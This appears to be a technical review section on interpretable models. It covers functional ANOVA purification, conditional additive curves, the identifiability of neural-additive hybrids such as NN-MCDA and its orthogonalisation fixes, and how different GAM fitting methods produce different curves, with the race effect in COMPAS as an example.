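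Correlation can even give a curve a shape that appears nowhere in the function. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works out the decomposition of the product x₁x₂ when both attributes have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of ρ. The main effect of each attribute is

(ρ / (1 + ρ²)) (x² − 1)

With independent attributes, the curve for x₁ is zero. With ρ = 0.5, it is the U-shaped curve 0.4(x₁² − 1). The two attributes tend to be high together or low together, and both cases give a positive product, so x₁ alone partly predicts the product. But for any fixed x₂, the product is a straight line in x₁. If x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from −2 to 0 increases the product by 2, although the curve falls by 1.6 over the same interval. The curve correctly describes how the function varies across the population, but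 not the effect of changing x₁ alone.

#### Choosing the weights

Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the right choice for w, but analysts rarely know it. The researchers compare equal weights, weights from the training data, and a mixture of the two. Equal weights count a combination that never occurs as much as a common one. Weights from the training data are noisy where there are few cases.

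Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, estimates the decomposition of a tree model from a sample of the data, without needing the distribution. He applied it to a simulated outcome that depended on four of six correlated attributes, and compared the results with an EBM. The EBM's curves for the two irrelevant attributes were not flat, even when the number of cases grew from 10,000 to 40,000. This is probably because an EBM fits its main effects before its pairwise interactions, so an irrelevant attribute can help approximate an interaction among attributes it correlates with. The error was only about half a per cent of the outcome's variance, but a reader using the curves to find irrelevant attributes would have missed both.

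#### When a combination never occurs

If nobody takes both drugs, w is zero for that combination and the decomposition is not unique. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only three of the four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes occur. A constant and two main effects can then reproduce any function on the data, so fitting the data never requires an interaction. The researchers choose the simplest decomposition, which uses main effects first, and point out that any GAM-like model of sparse categorical data has the same problem. Their choice is sensible for describing existing patients, but it provides no evidence about the first patient who takes both drugs.

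Strong correlation can have a similar effect even when no combination has disappeared. According to *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026), higher-order interactions become harder to distinguish from simpler terms as correlation grows, and a model that must select one order may select a different one each time it is retrained.

### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of model with pairwise interactions: a GA²M, which fits its main effects first, and XGBoost limited to trees with two levels of splits. The XGBoost model does not favor main effects over interactions, so its interaction tables can contain much of what belongs in the main-effect curves.

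On the California housing data, XGBoost's unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which the researchers traced to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The error was easy to recognize because there are no houses in the ocean, but a similar artifact in a table of two blood tests would be much harder to spot.

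In the GA²M for deaths in intensive care, purification left the age curve almost unchanged but considerably altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions. Near a value of 50, the shape of that curve depended on the weights used. Fitting main effects first therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals, because purification moved noise into them from the heat maps, where few readers would notice it.

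The third dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial system that courts use in bail decisions to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending and to imitate the system's scores. Purification changed the main effects markedly, and the size of these effects varied with the choice of weights. An auditor who quotes an attribute's effect from such a model therefore needs to state which population the number refers to.

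Purification can also change how researchers interpret simulations. An earlier study tested random forests on genetic data generated from several models, including one called "interaction only" and one called "synergistic", and reached a pessimistic conclusion about how well forests learn interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified these models with equal weights and found that the two interactions were equally strong. Even the "interaction only" model had main effects, and those in the synergistic model were three times as large. They conclude that forests do find interactions, but more readily between attributes with strong main effects.

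Whether two attributes interact also depends on the scale of the outcome, so a claim that they interact is incomplete without the scale. For example, the product x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, which contains none.

### Flat curves and opposite effects

Averaging can hide an effect completely. Suppose again that being on an upper floor raises a flat's price by €20,000 if the building has a lift and lowers it by €20,000 if it doesn't. If half the buildings have lifts, independently of the floor, the floor's curve is flat and its importance score is 0, although the floor matters to every buyer. If 90% have lifts, upper floors have an average advantage of €16,000. A flat main effect can therefore mean either that the attribute has no effect or that its effects, which may be large, cancel out in this population.

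The amount that main effects leave out varies widely between models. Ferrere and colleagues trained a neural network to classify poker hands, where the effect of a card depends mostly on the other cards. The main effects explained 0.3% of the variance in the network's output. For a model that classifies mushrooms, the main effects reproduced the output almost exactly. Before interpreting the curves from a decomposition, it is worth checking what share of the model's variance they explain.

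#### Separate curves for separate regions

A heat map can show the effect of the floor with and without a lift, and some hybrid models leave interactions to an unrestricted neural network. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead proposes drawing several curves for the same attribute. Each curve applies in one region, defined by simple conditions on other attributes. The researchers call the result a conditionally additive local model, or CALM.

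Their main example predicts hourly bike rentals. The model has one curve for the hour on working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another on days off, with a broad peak around midday. At 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. An ordinary GAM averages the two curves into one that describes neither kind of day well.

Training works in four steps:

1. Train an accurate model without restrictions, XGBoost by default.
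2. For each attribute, measure how much its effect in that model varies from case to case. Where it varies a lot, look for conditions on the other attributes that split the cases into groups with more uniform effects.
3. Keep only the splits that noticeably improve an additive imitation of the unrestricted model.
4. Fit one curve per region to the original data, with all the curves trained together.

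By default, each curve depends on at most two conditions, so an attribute has at most four curves.

In one simulation, the outcome contained log|x₂| multiplied by a sine function of x₃. The average effect of x₂ was close to zero. A plain GAM gave x₂ an almost flat curve and reached an R² of 0.53. CALM split x₃ into four ranges, fitted a separate curve for x₂ in each, and reached 0.96, while an EBM with pairs reached 0.97. When the effect of one attribute depended on the signs of two others, CALM reached 0.99. The EBM with pairs reached only 0.71, because heat maps of pairs can't represent an interaction among three attributes. This second comparison favours CALM, because the function consists of exactly the kind of switches that CALM searches for.

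The tests on 24 real datasets are more informative. CALM was more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 of them and level on 13. Against an EBM with pairs, it was better on one, level on 12 and worse on 11. The researchers call this broadly comparable, which is generous for regression, where CALM was worse on 8 of 14 datasets. Where XGBoost had an advantage over the plain GAM, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap with about eight extra curves, while the EBM added about 15 heat maps.

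More conditions per curve make the model more accurate but harder to read. In regression, one condition closed 17% of the gap, two closed 37% and three closed 49%, while the typical number of interactions in the model grew from about 2 to 5 to 10.

Changing one attribute can also change which curve applies to another. In the bike model, temperature and year each have one curve for the hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving a case from 6 to 7 am therefore changes the prediction by the difference on the hour's curve plus a jump of between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other attributes. The plots mark these switches with dotted lines. Between the lines, a difference on the curve is exactly the change in the prediction. For example, from 8 to 10 am, predicted rentals fall by 353 on every working day and rise by 134 on every day off. In the model with heat maps, the working-day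 change is mostly between −430 and −257, and a reader would have to combine eight terms to find it.

Even with separate curves, an interaction between two attributes can be divided between them in more than one way. A CALM could represent the drug score with two curves for drug 1, one rising by 1 for patients who take drug 2 and one flat for those who don't. Drug 2 would then have a single flat curve, and readers could tell that it matters only from the dotted line. Swapping the roles of the two drugs gives an equally accurate model. The researchers leave the identifiability of CALMs and their relation to functional ANOVA to future work.

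Another approach gives each attribute one number per case by dividing every purified interaction equally between the attributes involved. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, do this for models made of shallow trees. The resulting numbers are a form of Shapley value, the quantity on which SHAP is based. With equal weights, drug 1 gets 0.125 for a patient who takes only that drug, which is its main effect of 0.25 plus half of the interaction of −0.25. The numbers for all the attributes add up correctly, but this patient's explanation attributes harm to a drug that is harmless without the other.

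### Explanations that are hard to compute

Applying a cut-off to a score creates interactions even when the model has none. Suppose late payments and high debt each add 1 to a borrower's score, and a lender refuses anyone who scores 1.5 or more. The score is additive, but the refusal is the AND function of the two problems, since the lender refuses only borrowers who have both. The model's curves therefore explain the score completely but don't by themselves explain the refusal, which is what a refused applicant wants to understand.

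This is one reason why the complexity results proved by Bassan and colleagues are so mixed. Reading the contributions to a score takes one evaluation of each curve. Other explanations can be easy or hard to compute, depending on the kind of curve and the values the attributes can take. In the table, "easy" means that a method exists whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no such method exists under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

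| Question | A short list of values per attribute | Continuous attributes, splines | Continuous attributes, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does each attribute contribute to the score? | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| What are the SHAP values for the score? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What are the SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of attributes whose change could reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
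| Can a given attribute ever change the decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The proofs for SHAP assume that the attributes are independent. An attribute's SHAP value for the score is then its contribution minus the average of its curve, so the program only has to compute that average. For the decision, the cut-off applies to the total score, so an attribute's effect depends on the other attributes, and the program again has to count combinations.

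The last row may look surprising, because one might expect to answer the question by checking whether the curve is flat. With a short list of values, a curve can rise and fall and still never carry anyone across the cut-off, because no combination of the other attributes brings the score close enough to it. Ruling this out can require a search through all the combinations. With continuous attributes and splines, the proof reduces the question to whether the curve is flat. (That works only if the other attributes can bring the score as close to the cut-off as necessary.)

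Boosted trees are as hard as neural networks in these proofs, but this matters little for an EBM in practice, because a program can scan each curve's lookup table for the highest and lowest entries. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing continuous attributes into intervals, which moves a model into the first column. Additive models have an advantage in that column, because most of the questions that are easy for them are hard for ordinary neural networks, as are all the questions that are hard for additive models. Most of this advantage disappears with continuous attributes.

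Bassan and colleagues leave open how interactions affect these results, but the classic max-cut problem gives part of the answer. The task in max-cut is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A model with one yes-or-no attribute per point and one pair term per link can represent this exactly, and its highest possible score is the number of links between the groups in the best division. Because max-cut is NP-hard, even finding the highest score of a model with pair terms can be intractable, although every attribute has only two values and a person could easily read each table.

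## Additive curves trained beside a neural network

Some researchers leave interactions to an unrestricted neural network and show readers only the per-attribute curves, rather than drawing the interactions as heat maps or conditional curves. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a hybrid of this kind, NN-MCDA, in *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making*. They wanted marginal value functions that a decision-maker could read, without three assumptions that limit methods like UTA: preference independence, monotonic preferences and a small set of examples.

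### How NN-MCDA works

For a case with n attributes, the score is

U(x) = α [w₁v₁(x₁) + … + w_n v_n(x_n)] + (1 − α) f(x₁, …, x_n)

Each v_j is a marginal value function, w_j is its weight, and f is a neural network that takes all the attributes as inputs. The mixing parameter α ranges from 0, where the model is an ordinary neural network, to 1, where it is purely additive.

Each curve is a polynomial with no constant term:

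v_j(x) = p_j1 x + p_j2 x² + … + p_jD x^D

Guo and colleagues preferred polynomials to boosted trees because trade-offs depend on slopes, and a polynomial has a slope everywhere. They found that a degree D of 2 or 3 was usually enough. *Research on Preference Disaggregation Based Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* describes a second hybrid that uses piecewise-linear curves.

Training goes as follows:

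1. Compute the powers of each attribute (x, x² and so on) and use them as inputs for both the curves and the network.
2. Add the two parts together and convert the sum to a probability with the logistic function.
3. Measure the average squared difference between these probabilities and the recorded outcomes, which are 0 or 1.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the polynomials, the weights, the network and α, all at the same time, and repeat.

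In a ranking problem, each example is a pair of options, and the model predicts whether the first is at least as good as the second. Its inputs are the differences between the powers of the two options' attribute values. The additive part still gives each option its own score, but the network part doesn't have to, so the model can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

Guo and colleagues propose four ways to read the curves:

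- Importance: a curve that stays close to zero means that the attribute matters little, or that the model has got the curve wrong. An expert should decide which. They also compare the weights, rescaled to add up to 1.
- Turning points: a firm's ratio of cash to total assets, for instance, can be too low or too high.
- Sign: the attribute raises the prediction where the curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below. The crossing point gives a threshold.
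- Curvature: a bigger discount might attract buyers quickly at first and then more slowly, once they start to suspect poor quality.

They also interpret α as a measure of how complicated the data are. A value near 0 is supposed to mean that the attributes interact and preference independence fails, while a value near 1 is supposed to mean that a simpler model would be enough.

### Recovering known curves

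To see whether NN-MCDA finds the right curves, Guo and colleagues generated data from four artificial models with three attributes each. They fitted cubic curves beside a network and compared plots of the fitted and true curves.

| Model | True curves | Interactions | What NN-MCDA recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three straight lines | None | All three lines |
| 2 | Three cubics | All pairs | The changes of direction in all three, and the curvature of two |
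| 3 | A polynomial of degree 15, a sigmoid and an exponential | None | The main shapes, but not the bend in the sigmoid |
| 4 | The same as in model 3 | All pairs and all three together | Part of the shapes |

Linear regression did equally well on the first model and worse on the others. For models 2 and 4, though, the correct curve is unclear because an interaction can contain main effects. Suppose the interactions in model 2 are products such as x₁x₂, with attributes spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each attribute then appears in two products, which together add 1 to its average slope. Linear regression gave two attributes the opposite direction from their true curves. Guo and colleagues count this as a failure, but the direction may have been right for the average effect.

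### Universities, depression and bank deposits

The first real dataset covers 250 universities. Guo and colleagues used four indicators (employers' presence on campus, alumni outcomes, research partnerships with companies, and graduate employment) to predict which of two universities has the better reputation among employers. The second dataset covers 17,696 older Americans in the 2014 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, 9,816 of whom reported at least one symptom of depression. Its attributes are age, years of education, length of the longest marriage, out-of-pocket medical spending, and body mass index.

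The table gives each model's AUC on test data, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The "curves only" model is a logistic regression on the same powers, equivalent to fixing α at 1.

| Data and degree | Curves only | GAM | NN-MCDA | Network only | α in NN-MCDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.899 |
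| Universities, 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.497 |
| Universities, 3 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.435 |
| Depression, 3 | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.393 |

On the depression data, NN-MCDA matched the network and clearly beat the GAM. On the university data, its lead over the GAM was about 0.02, which may not mean much because all 31,125 pairs come from 250 institutions. A hybrid's accuracy is poor evidence that its curves are right, because its network can compensate for a bad curve.

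Guo and colleagues judged the curves largely by whether they looked plausible. They found the GAM's curves unstable and hard to explain, whereas three of NN-MCDA's four university curves rise throughout, which fits common knowledge. In the GAM for depression, risk rose with education and length of marriage, a result they call "quite counter-intuitive (if not wrong)". NN-MCDA's curve for age crosses zero at 71.58 years. They preferred this to the crossings at 95.83 in the logistic regression and around 90 in the GAM, which disagree with the medical literature.

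Checking that the curves look plausible is a weak test of a hybrid, because the strange part of an attribute's effect can end up in the network, where no reader will find it. A GAM can represent that effect only in the attribute's curve, so a strange curve can be a sign of something strange in the data. Here, for example, age and length of marriage overlap because age limits how long anyone can have been married.

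The third dataset has 40,787 telemarketing calls in which a bank tried to sell long-term deposits. Guo and colleagues drew curves for 11 numeric attributes and gave the network all 48. The average AUC was about 0.889. They concluded that clients under 55 are less likely to buy and that the bank should target older ones. One of the 11 attributes is the length of the last call. A bank can't know this before making the call, so the AUC overstates how well the model could choose whom to call.

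### The network can hide or reverse a curve

The network takes every attribute as an input, so it can represent any effect that a curve can. Let h be any function of the first attribute. Adding h to that attribute's contribution and subtracting it from the network's leaves every prediction unchanged:

[αw₁v₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [(1 − α) f(x) − h(x₁)]

If h is a polynomial of degree D or less with no constant, the first bracket is still a curve that NN-MCDA allows, and a large enough network can approximate the second bracket arbitrarily closely. So a rising curve and a falling one can belong to equally accurate models. More data can't determine which curve is right, even if the attributes are independent, and neither can centring.

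Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021) made this argument in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* about semi-structured regression, the statisticians' name for a readable regression added to a neural network. The documentation of their software, *deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the problem with a toy example that generates 1,000 cases from y = 2x plus noise and trains a linear term for x beside a network that also takes x. The linear term got a coefficient of 0.91, while ordinary linear regression on the same data gave 2.01, so more than half of the effect had gone into the network.

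The effect of correcting the additive curves varies a lot across larger examples. Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, predicted the forces on people's joints from wearable sensor signals. The readable part of their model showed no effect for a gyroscope on the shank, because the network accounted for almost all of the prediction. After a correction, clear patterns appeared. But in a model of flight delays trained on US records from 1987 to 2008, the same kind of correction barely changed most of the curves. Only those for scheduled departure and arrival times changed much.

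NN-MCDA's curves changed little when Guo and colleagues gave the depression network extra attributes that had no curves of their own. Adding gender and smoking raised the AUC from 0.669 to 0.675, and adding two more attributes, about home care and health problems that limit work, raised it to 0.708. The curves' stability is mildly reassuring. It may mean that training usually divides an effect between the curve and the network, as in the toy example, instead of making them push the prediction in opposite directions. The curves would then tend to have the right direction but the wrong size, though the model doesn't guarantee even the direction.

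### What α and the weights measure

The depression model has an α of 0.393. Multiplying every curve by 0.437 and the network's output by 6.07, then setting α to 0.9, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Guo and colleagues recommend a simple additive model when α reaches 0.9 and say that 0.393 indicates interactions, so their rule leads to opposite conclusions about two versions of the same model.

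The university results show the problem too. All three rows of the table use the same universities, so any interactions between their attributes are also the same. Yet α fell from 0.899 to 0.435 when the curves became more flexible. If α measured complexity, it should have risen, since more flexible curves can explain more on their own.

In another test, Guo and colleagues fixed α in advance, trying 20 values. High values worked best on simple artificial data and low values on complicated data. The model can represent the same functions at any α strictly between 0 and 1, so the differences must come from training, which they stopped after 250 rounds. A higher α makes the curves learn faster relative to the network, so α is useful as a setting but not as a measurement.

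For the same reason, their proposed training penalty of (1 − α)² can't guarantee a more readable model. The model can satisfy it by rescaling.

The weights have a similar defect. Doubling w_j and halving the coefficients of v_j leaves their product unchanged, and making the weights sum to 1 doesn't fix this while the curves are on arbitrary scales. Guo and colleagues report weights of 0.221 for body mass index, 0.218 for medical spending and 0.155 for age, and advise doctors to give priority to patients' weight and finances, but the reported weights can't justify that advice. In UTA, an attribute's weight is the range of its curve. If NN-MCDA used the range of w_j v_j over the data, its weights would at least describe the curves it displays, though the network could still capture part of each effect.

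### Where the risk starts to rise

Guo and colleagues conclude that the risk of depression doesn't increase with age before 71.58 and increases afterwards. However, 71.58 is the age at which the curve crosses zero, and a curve can start to rise long before it crosses zero. For example, the curve x² − 0.6x starts at 0, falls to −0.09 at x = 0.3, then rises and crosses zero at x = 0.6.

The position of zero also has little to do with depression. A polynomial without a constant is always 0 when its input is 0, so the sign of a contribution depends on how the analyst scales the attribute. Guo and colleagues scaled the university data to run from 0 to 1, but they don't mention scaling the depression data. If they treated age the same way, 0 stands for 18 years, the lowest age in the data, and 1 for 104. The sign then shows whether the age contribution is higher or lower than an 18-year-old's,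 though hardly any respondents were under 45.

On that scale, 71.58 years is 0.623. Guo and colleagues describe the curve as convex. Any cubic that is convex over the whole range and equals zero at 0 and 0.623 reaches its minimum between 0.29 and 0.36, or between the ages of 43 and 49. The curve would therefore be rising for most people in the study, including nearly all of those the threshold places in the safe period. If the ages were not scaled, the minimum would be at an even younger age.

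The plots also have a dashed line at zero, which Guo and colleagues describe as a probability of 50%. This is true only for someone whose other contributions and network output sum to zero. The conclusion that bank clients under 55 are less likely to buy has the same weakness if 55 is just where the age curve crosses zero.

Centring the curves would make their sign easier to interpret, as in any GAM. The turning point is a better guide than the sign to where risk starts to rise, but it too describes only the part of age's effect that the curve shows.

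### Projecting the network away from the curves

Statisticians make the curves unique by adding a rule: whatever the additive terms can express belongs to them, and the network keeps the rest. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, applies the rule after training:

1. Train the hybrid without any restriction.
2. Take the network's outputs for all the training cases and fit them by linear regression, using the additive terms as inputs. For NN-MCDA, these would be a constant and the powers of each attribute.
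3. Add the regression coefficients to the coefficients of the curves.
4. Subtract the fitted values from the network's output, so that only the residuals remain there.

What leaves the network goes into the curves, so the predictions don't change. In the toy example, the regression should find a slope of about 1.1 in the network's output, which brings the coefficient from 0.91 to about 2. In matrix form, with X for the table of additive terms, r for the network's outputs and b for the coefficients of the curves, the corrected coefficients are

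b + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr

The name for this is orthogonalisation, because the remaining residuals are orthogonal to every additive term, as in any linear regression.

The constant in step 2 is easy to overlook in a model like NN-MCDA, whose polynomials have no constant term. Suppose the network's output is 1 for every case and an attribute is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Regressing the output on that attribute without a constant gives a slope of 1.5, although the output doesn't depend on the attribute.

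Rügamer, Kolb and Klein had earlier built the projection into the network. Their "orthogonalisation cell" removes the additive terms from the outputs of the second-to-last layer at every training step. With this cell, the toy example gave a coefficient of 2.00.

They also tested it on simulated data with ten attributes, each with a linear and a curved effect, plus an interaction equal to the product of all ten. The method recovered the curves well except when the noise was very strong. But the test was easier than it looks, because the product of ten numbers between −1 and 1 is nearly always tiny (its standard deviation here was 0.004), so the network had almost nothing to learn. The experiment shows that a network with the cell doesn't distort the curves when there is almost no interaction.

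Rügamer compared both versions of the projection with training without it, using simulated data whose true coefficients lay between −2.5 and 2.5. Without projection, the typical error in the coefficients was mostly above 1.5, about the same as guessing zero for every coefficient. With either version, the estimates were usually close to the true values, though the version applied during training was sometimes inaccurate.

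### What the projection costs

Projection slows training. In Rügamer's tests, the number of extra rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. Projection also works badly with small batches. If a batch has fewer cases than there are additive terms, the regression fits the network's output perfectly and the projection removes all of it. The telemarketing model has 33 terms, three for each of its 11 cubic curves, so the common batch size of 32 would reduce the network's output to zero. Predictions for one case also depend on the other cases in its batch, unless the user switches the projection off after training.

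Projection after training avoids these problems, since it can use the whole dataset and doesn't change the predictions. Rügamer compared the two methods on six datasets. The table shows the lowest average test error each method achieved with any of the network designs tried.

| Dataset | GAM | Projection during training | Projection after training | Network only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 120 | 110 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
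| Concrete strength | 7.1 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 120 | 57 | 58 |
| Energy use | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Yacht resistance | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The GAM and the model with projection during training had probably not finished learning the airfoil data. Rügamer attributes the error of 110 to the limited flexibility of projection during training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the outcomes are sound levels between about 103 and 141 decibels, and a model that always predicted the average would never be wrong by much more than 20. The concrete and yacht results are better evidence that projecting afterwards makes training easier.

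Projecting after training also works for NAMs, whose curves aren't known beforehand. Rügamer trained a NAM beside a network on Covid-19 infection rates in the United States. The high values of the location effect were concentrated in the north-east before the projection and mainly in the south after it.

### What a unique curve leaves out

The projection makes the curves unique only if no additive term is an exact combination of the others, so it does nothing about concurvity. If there are more terms than cases, the curves absorb everything the network has learned about the training data. When the curves have smoothness penalties, an unpenalised regression in step 2 moves too much into the spline curves. Rügamer solves this by using a penalised GAM for that step.

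As in functional ANOVA, which follows a similar rule, the corrected curves also depend on the population.

Some effects of a single attribute can also stay in the network. Suppose risk jumps at the midpoint of an attribute that is spread evenly over its range. The best cubic reproduces 86% of the variation from the jump. The other 14% involves no other attribute but stays in the network even after projection, so the network can contain more than interactions.

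Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, therefore call identifiability "only a necessary condition for interpretation". Their model adds a network to a logistic regression and projects during training. They then measure how well the readable part represents the whole, in three ways:

- the share of the variation in log-odds that comes from the readable part
- the share of cases in which the readable part alone would lead to a different decision, with a cut-off at a probability of 50%
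- for each attribute, the share of cases in which a small change that should raise the risk, according to its coefficient, lowers the full model's score

They tested the model on eight sets of credit records. The last column is for the attribute with the most sign errors.

| Dataset | Default rate | Variation from readable part | Different decisions | Wrong sign, worst attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
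| Thomas Loan | 26% | 98% | 0.5% | 5% |
| South German Credit | 30% | 96% | 3.0% | 16% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 26% | 95% | 2.8% | 4% |
| MyHome Loan | 40% | 94% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle Car Loan | 22% | 81% | 0.4% | 20% |
| UK Credit | 4% | 75% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 22% | 53% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7% | 40% | 3.4% | 22% |

These coefficients are unique and correctly describe the linear part of the model, but their signs can be wrong about what the whole model would do for a particular client. In the Taiwanese data, the sign is wrong for 9% of clients even for the best attribute, and for the worst it is little better than chance.

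The second measure is less informative than it looks. Only 4% of the borrowers in the UK data defaulted, so hardly anyone should have a predicted risk above 50%. At that cut-off, the readable part and the full model agree because both would accept nearly everybody. Medina-Olivares and colleagues conclude that the network has little effect on decisions in this data, but a lender with a lower cut-off, such as 8%, might find that it has a larger effect.

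The network improved accuracy most on the datasets where the readable part of the model explained least. On Give Me Some Credit, the AUC rose from 0.669 with logistic regression to 0.850 with the hybrid, and on the Taiwanese data it rose from 0.722 to 0.774. On the other six datasets, the hybrid's AUC was at most 0.01 higher, so a lender could use logistic regression there and explain its predictions in full.

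This pattern may arise partly because the readable part has only straight lines, so only the network can fit curves. Medina-Olivares and colleagues suggest replacing the linear part with a GAM. Its flexible curves might make a larger share of the Give Me Some Credit model readable.

The same measurements would be useful for NN-MCDA's depression model, where the hybrid's AUC was 0.056 higher than the GAM's. An analyst would first have to project the network's output onto the powers of the five attributes. The corrected curves could explain well over or well under 39% of the variation, because α has no fixed relation to that share.

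## Equally accurate models with different curves

Even without a neural network beside it that could absorb part of an effect, a GAM's curves depend on the algorithm that fits them. Chang and colleagues measured how much by training nine kinds of GAM on ten classification datasets. The datasets range in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 transactions, a few of them fraudulent. The others concern breast cancer, pneumonia, deaths in hospital and intensive care, income, cancelled subscriptions and reoffending. The researchers tuned each method separately and trained it on five random splits of each dataset.

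The table gives each method's average AUC and two measures of its curves, feature density and worst-case fidelity, which the following pages explain. A dash means the researchers give no figure.

| Method | How it builds a curve | Average AUC | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, attributes in turn | 86.6% | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Best-first EBM | Small trees, always on the most useful attribute | 86.2% | 16.2 | 22.8 |
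| XGBoost | Trees with one split, on the most useful attribute | 86.6% | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| XGBoost, random attribute | Trees with one split, on an attribute drawn at random | 86.5% | 21.7 | – |
| Fused lasso | A height for every value, with a penalty on differences between neighbours | 86.4% | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Splines | Cubic pieces with a smoothness penalty | 86.5% | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 85.3% | 19.4 | 20.3 |
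| Indicator regression | Up to 255 separate heights, ignoring their order | 85.2% | – | 19.0 |
| Marginal regression | The average outcome at each value, times one weight | 83.5% | – | 1.1 |

The EBM, XGBoost, splines and the fused lasso are within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy, so an analyst choosing by accuracy could reasonably pick any of the four. Allowing interactions didn't help on average. XGBoost with deeper trees also reached 86.6%, and a random forest reached only 85.5%.

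### Race in the COMPAS records

The COMPAS dataset has six attributes for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The best-first EBM's curve for race is nearly flat, which suggests that race has no effect, while the splines and the fused lasso show a strong effect. The three models' AUCs on this dataset are 74.5%, 74.3% and 74.2%, respectively, and each varies by about 1.5 points across splits, so the data can't show which curve is right.

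The four leading methods, which don't include the best-first EBM, also produce different curves. The fused lasso's curve for length of stay is flat, while the splines show risk rising steeply as stays get longer. Chang and colleagues suspect the splines are wrong here, because splines tend to extrapolate too confidently where there are few cases.

The flat race curve comes from the order in which the best-first EBM adds its trees. It always puts the next tree on the attribute that reduces the error most. If a strong attribute is correlated with a weak one, the strong attribute's curve picks up part of the weak one's effect first, and training may stop before the weak attribute gets many trees. (This takes only ordinary correlation, not the near-duplicates that cause severe concurvity.)

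Suppose two attributes each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The outcome rises by 0.5 per unit of the first and 0.1 per unit of the second. Boosting adds small corrections to two straight lines and stops when the model explains 90% of the variation it could explain.

| | Slope for first attribute | Slope for second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Most useful attribute next | 0.40 | 0 |
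| Attributes in turn | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The two fitted models are equally accurate. The best-first method misses the second attribute's effect, while the method that takes turns between attributes overstates it by half. Longer training would bring both models to the true slopes in this example. With real records, training longer would also make the models fit noise, so the software stops early.

So the ordinary EBM's larger race effect isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which curve is right, and recommend the ordinary EBM as the better tool for finding possible bias. That seems sensible for a first screening, since a flat curve gives no reason to look closer and could leave a real bias unnoticed, while a false alarm would be investigated. Their EBM took the attributes strictly in turn, but since 2024 the software has mixed in some greedy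 steps by default, so its curves for weak attributes may now be flatter.

### How widely a model spreads its effects

Chang and colleagues' feature density shows how many attributes a trained model relies on:

1. Remove all the curves, measure the test error with the constant alone, and call this error 100.
2. Put back the curve that most reduces the error on a separate validation set, and measure the test error again.
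3. Repeat until all the curves are back, and call the final error 0.
4. Plot the error against the share of curves restored, and compute the area under the line.

The result is close to 0 if one or two attributes contribute nearly everything, and close to 50 if all attributes contribute equally. As expected, the ordinary EBM has a higher average (20.4) than the best-first EBM (16.2). Splines follow no clear pattern, with the lowest density of eight methods on the income data and the highest on the breast cancer data.

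On COMPAS, all eight densities lie between 17.0 and 18.3, even though the race curves range from flat to steep. Race adds little to overall accuracy, so dropping it hardly changes the area. An auditor can't tell from this number whether a model has neglected a particular attribute.

#### Losses for small groups

An attribute that barely improves a model's predictions overall can still matter for a small group. The researchers compared cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. On COMPAS, the best-first EBM's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants (0.500 instead of 0.470). Removing race from the ordinary EBM had nearly the same effect, raising its loss by 0.1% overall and 6.1% for Asian defendants.

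The data include only 31 Asian defendants, so a difference of 0.03 per person adds up to about 0.9 for the whole group. One person could account for all of it if the predicted probability of that person's actual outcome fell from 60% to 24%. Among the 11 Native American defendants, the best-first EBM did 2.3% better than the ordinary one.

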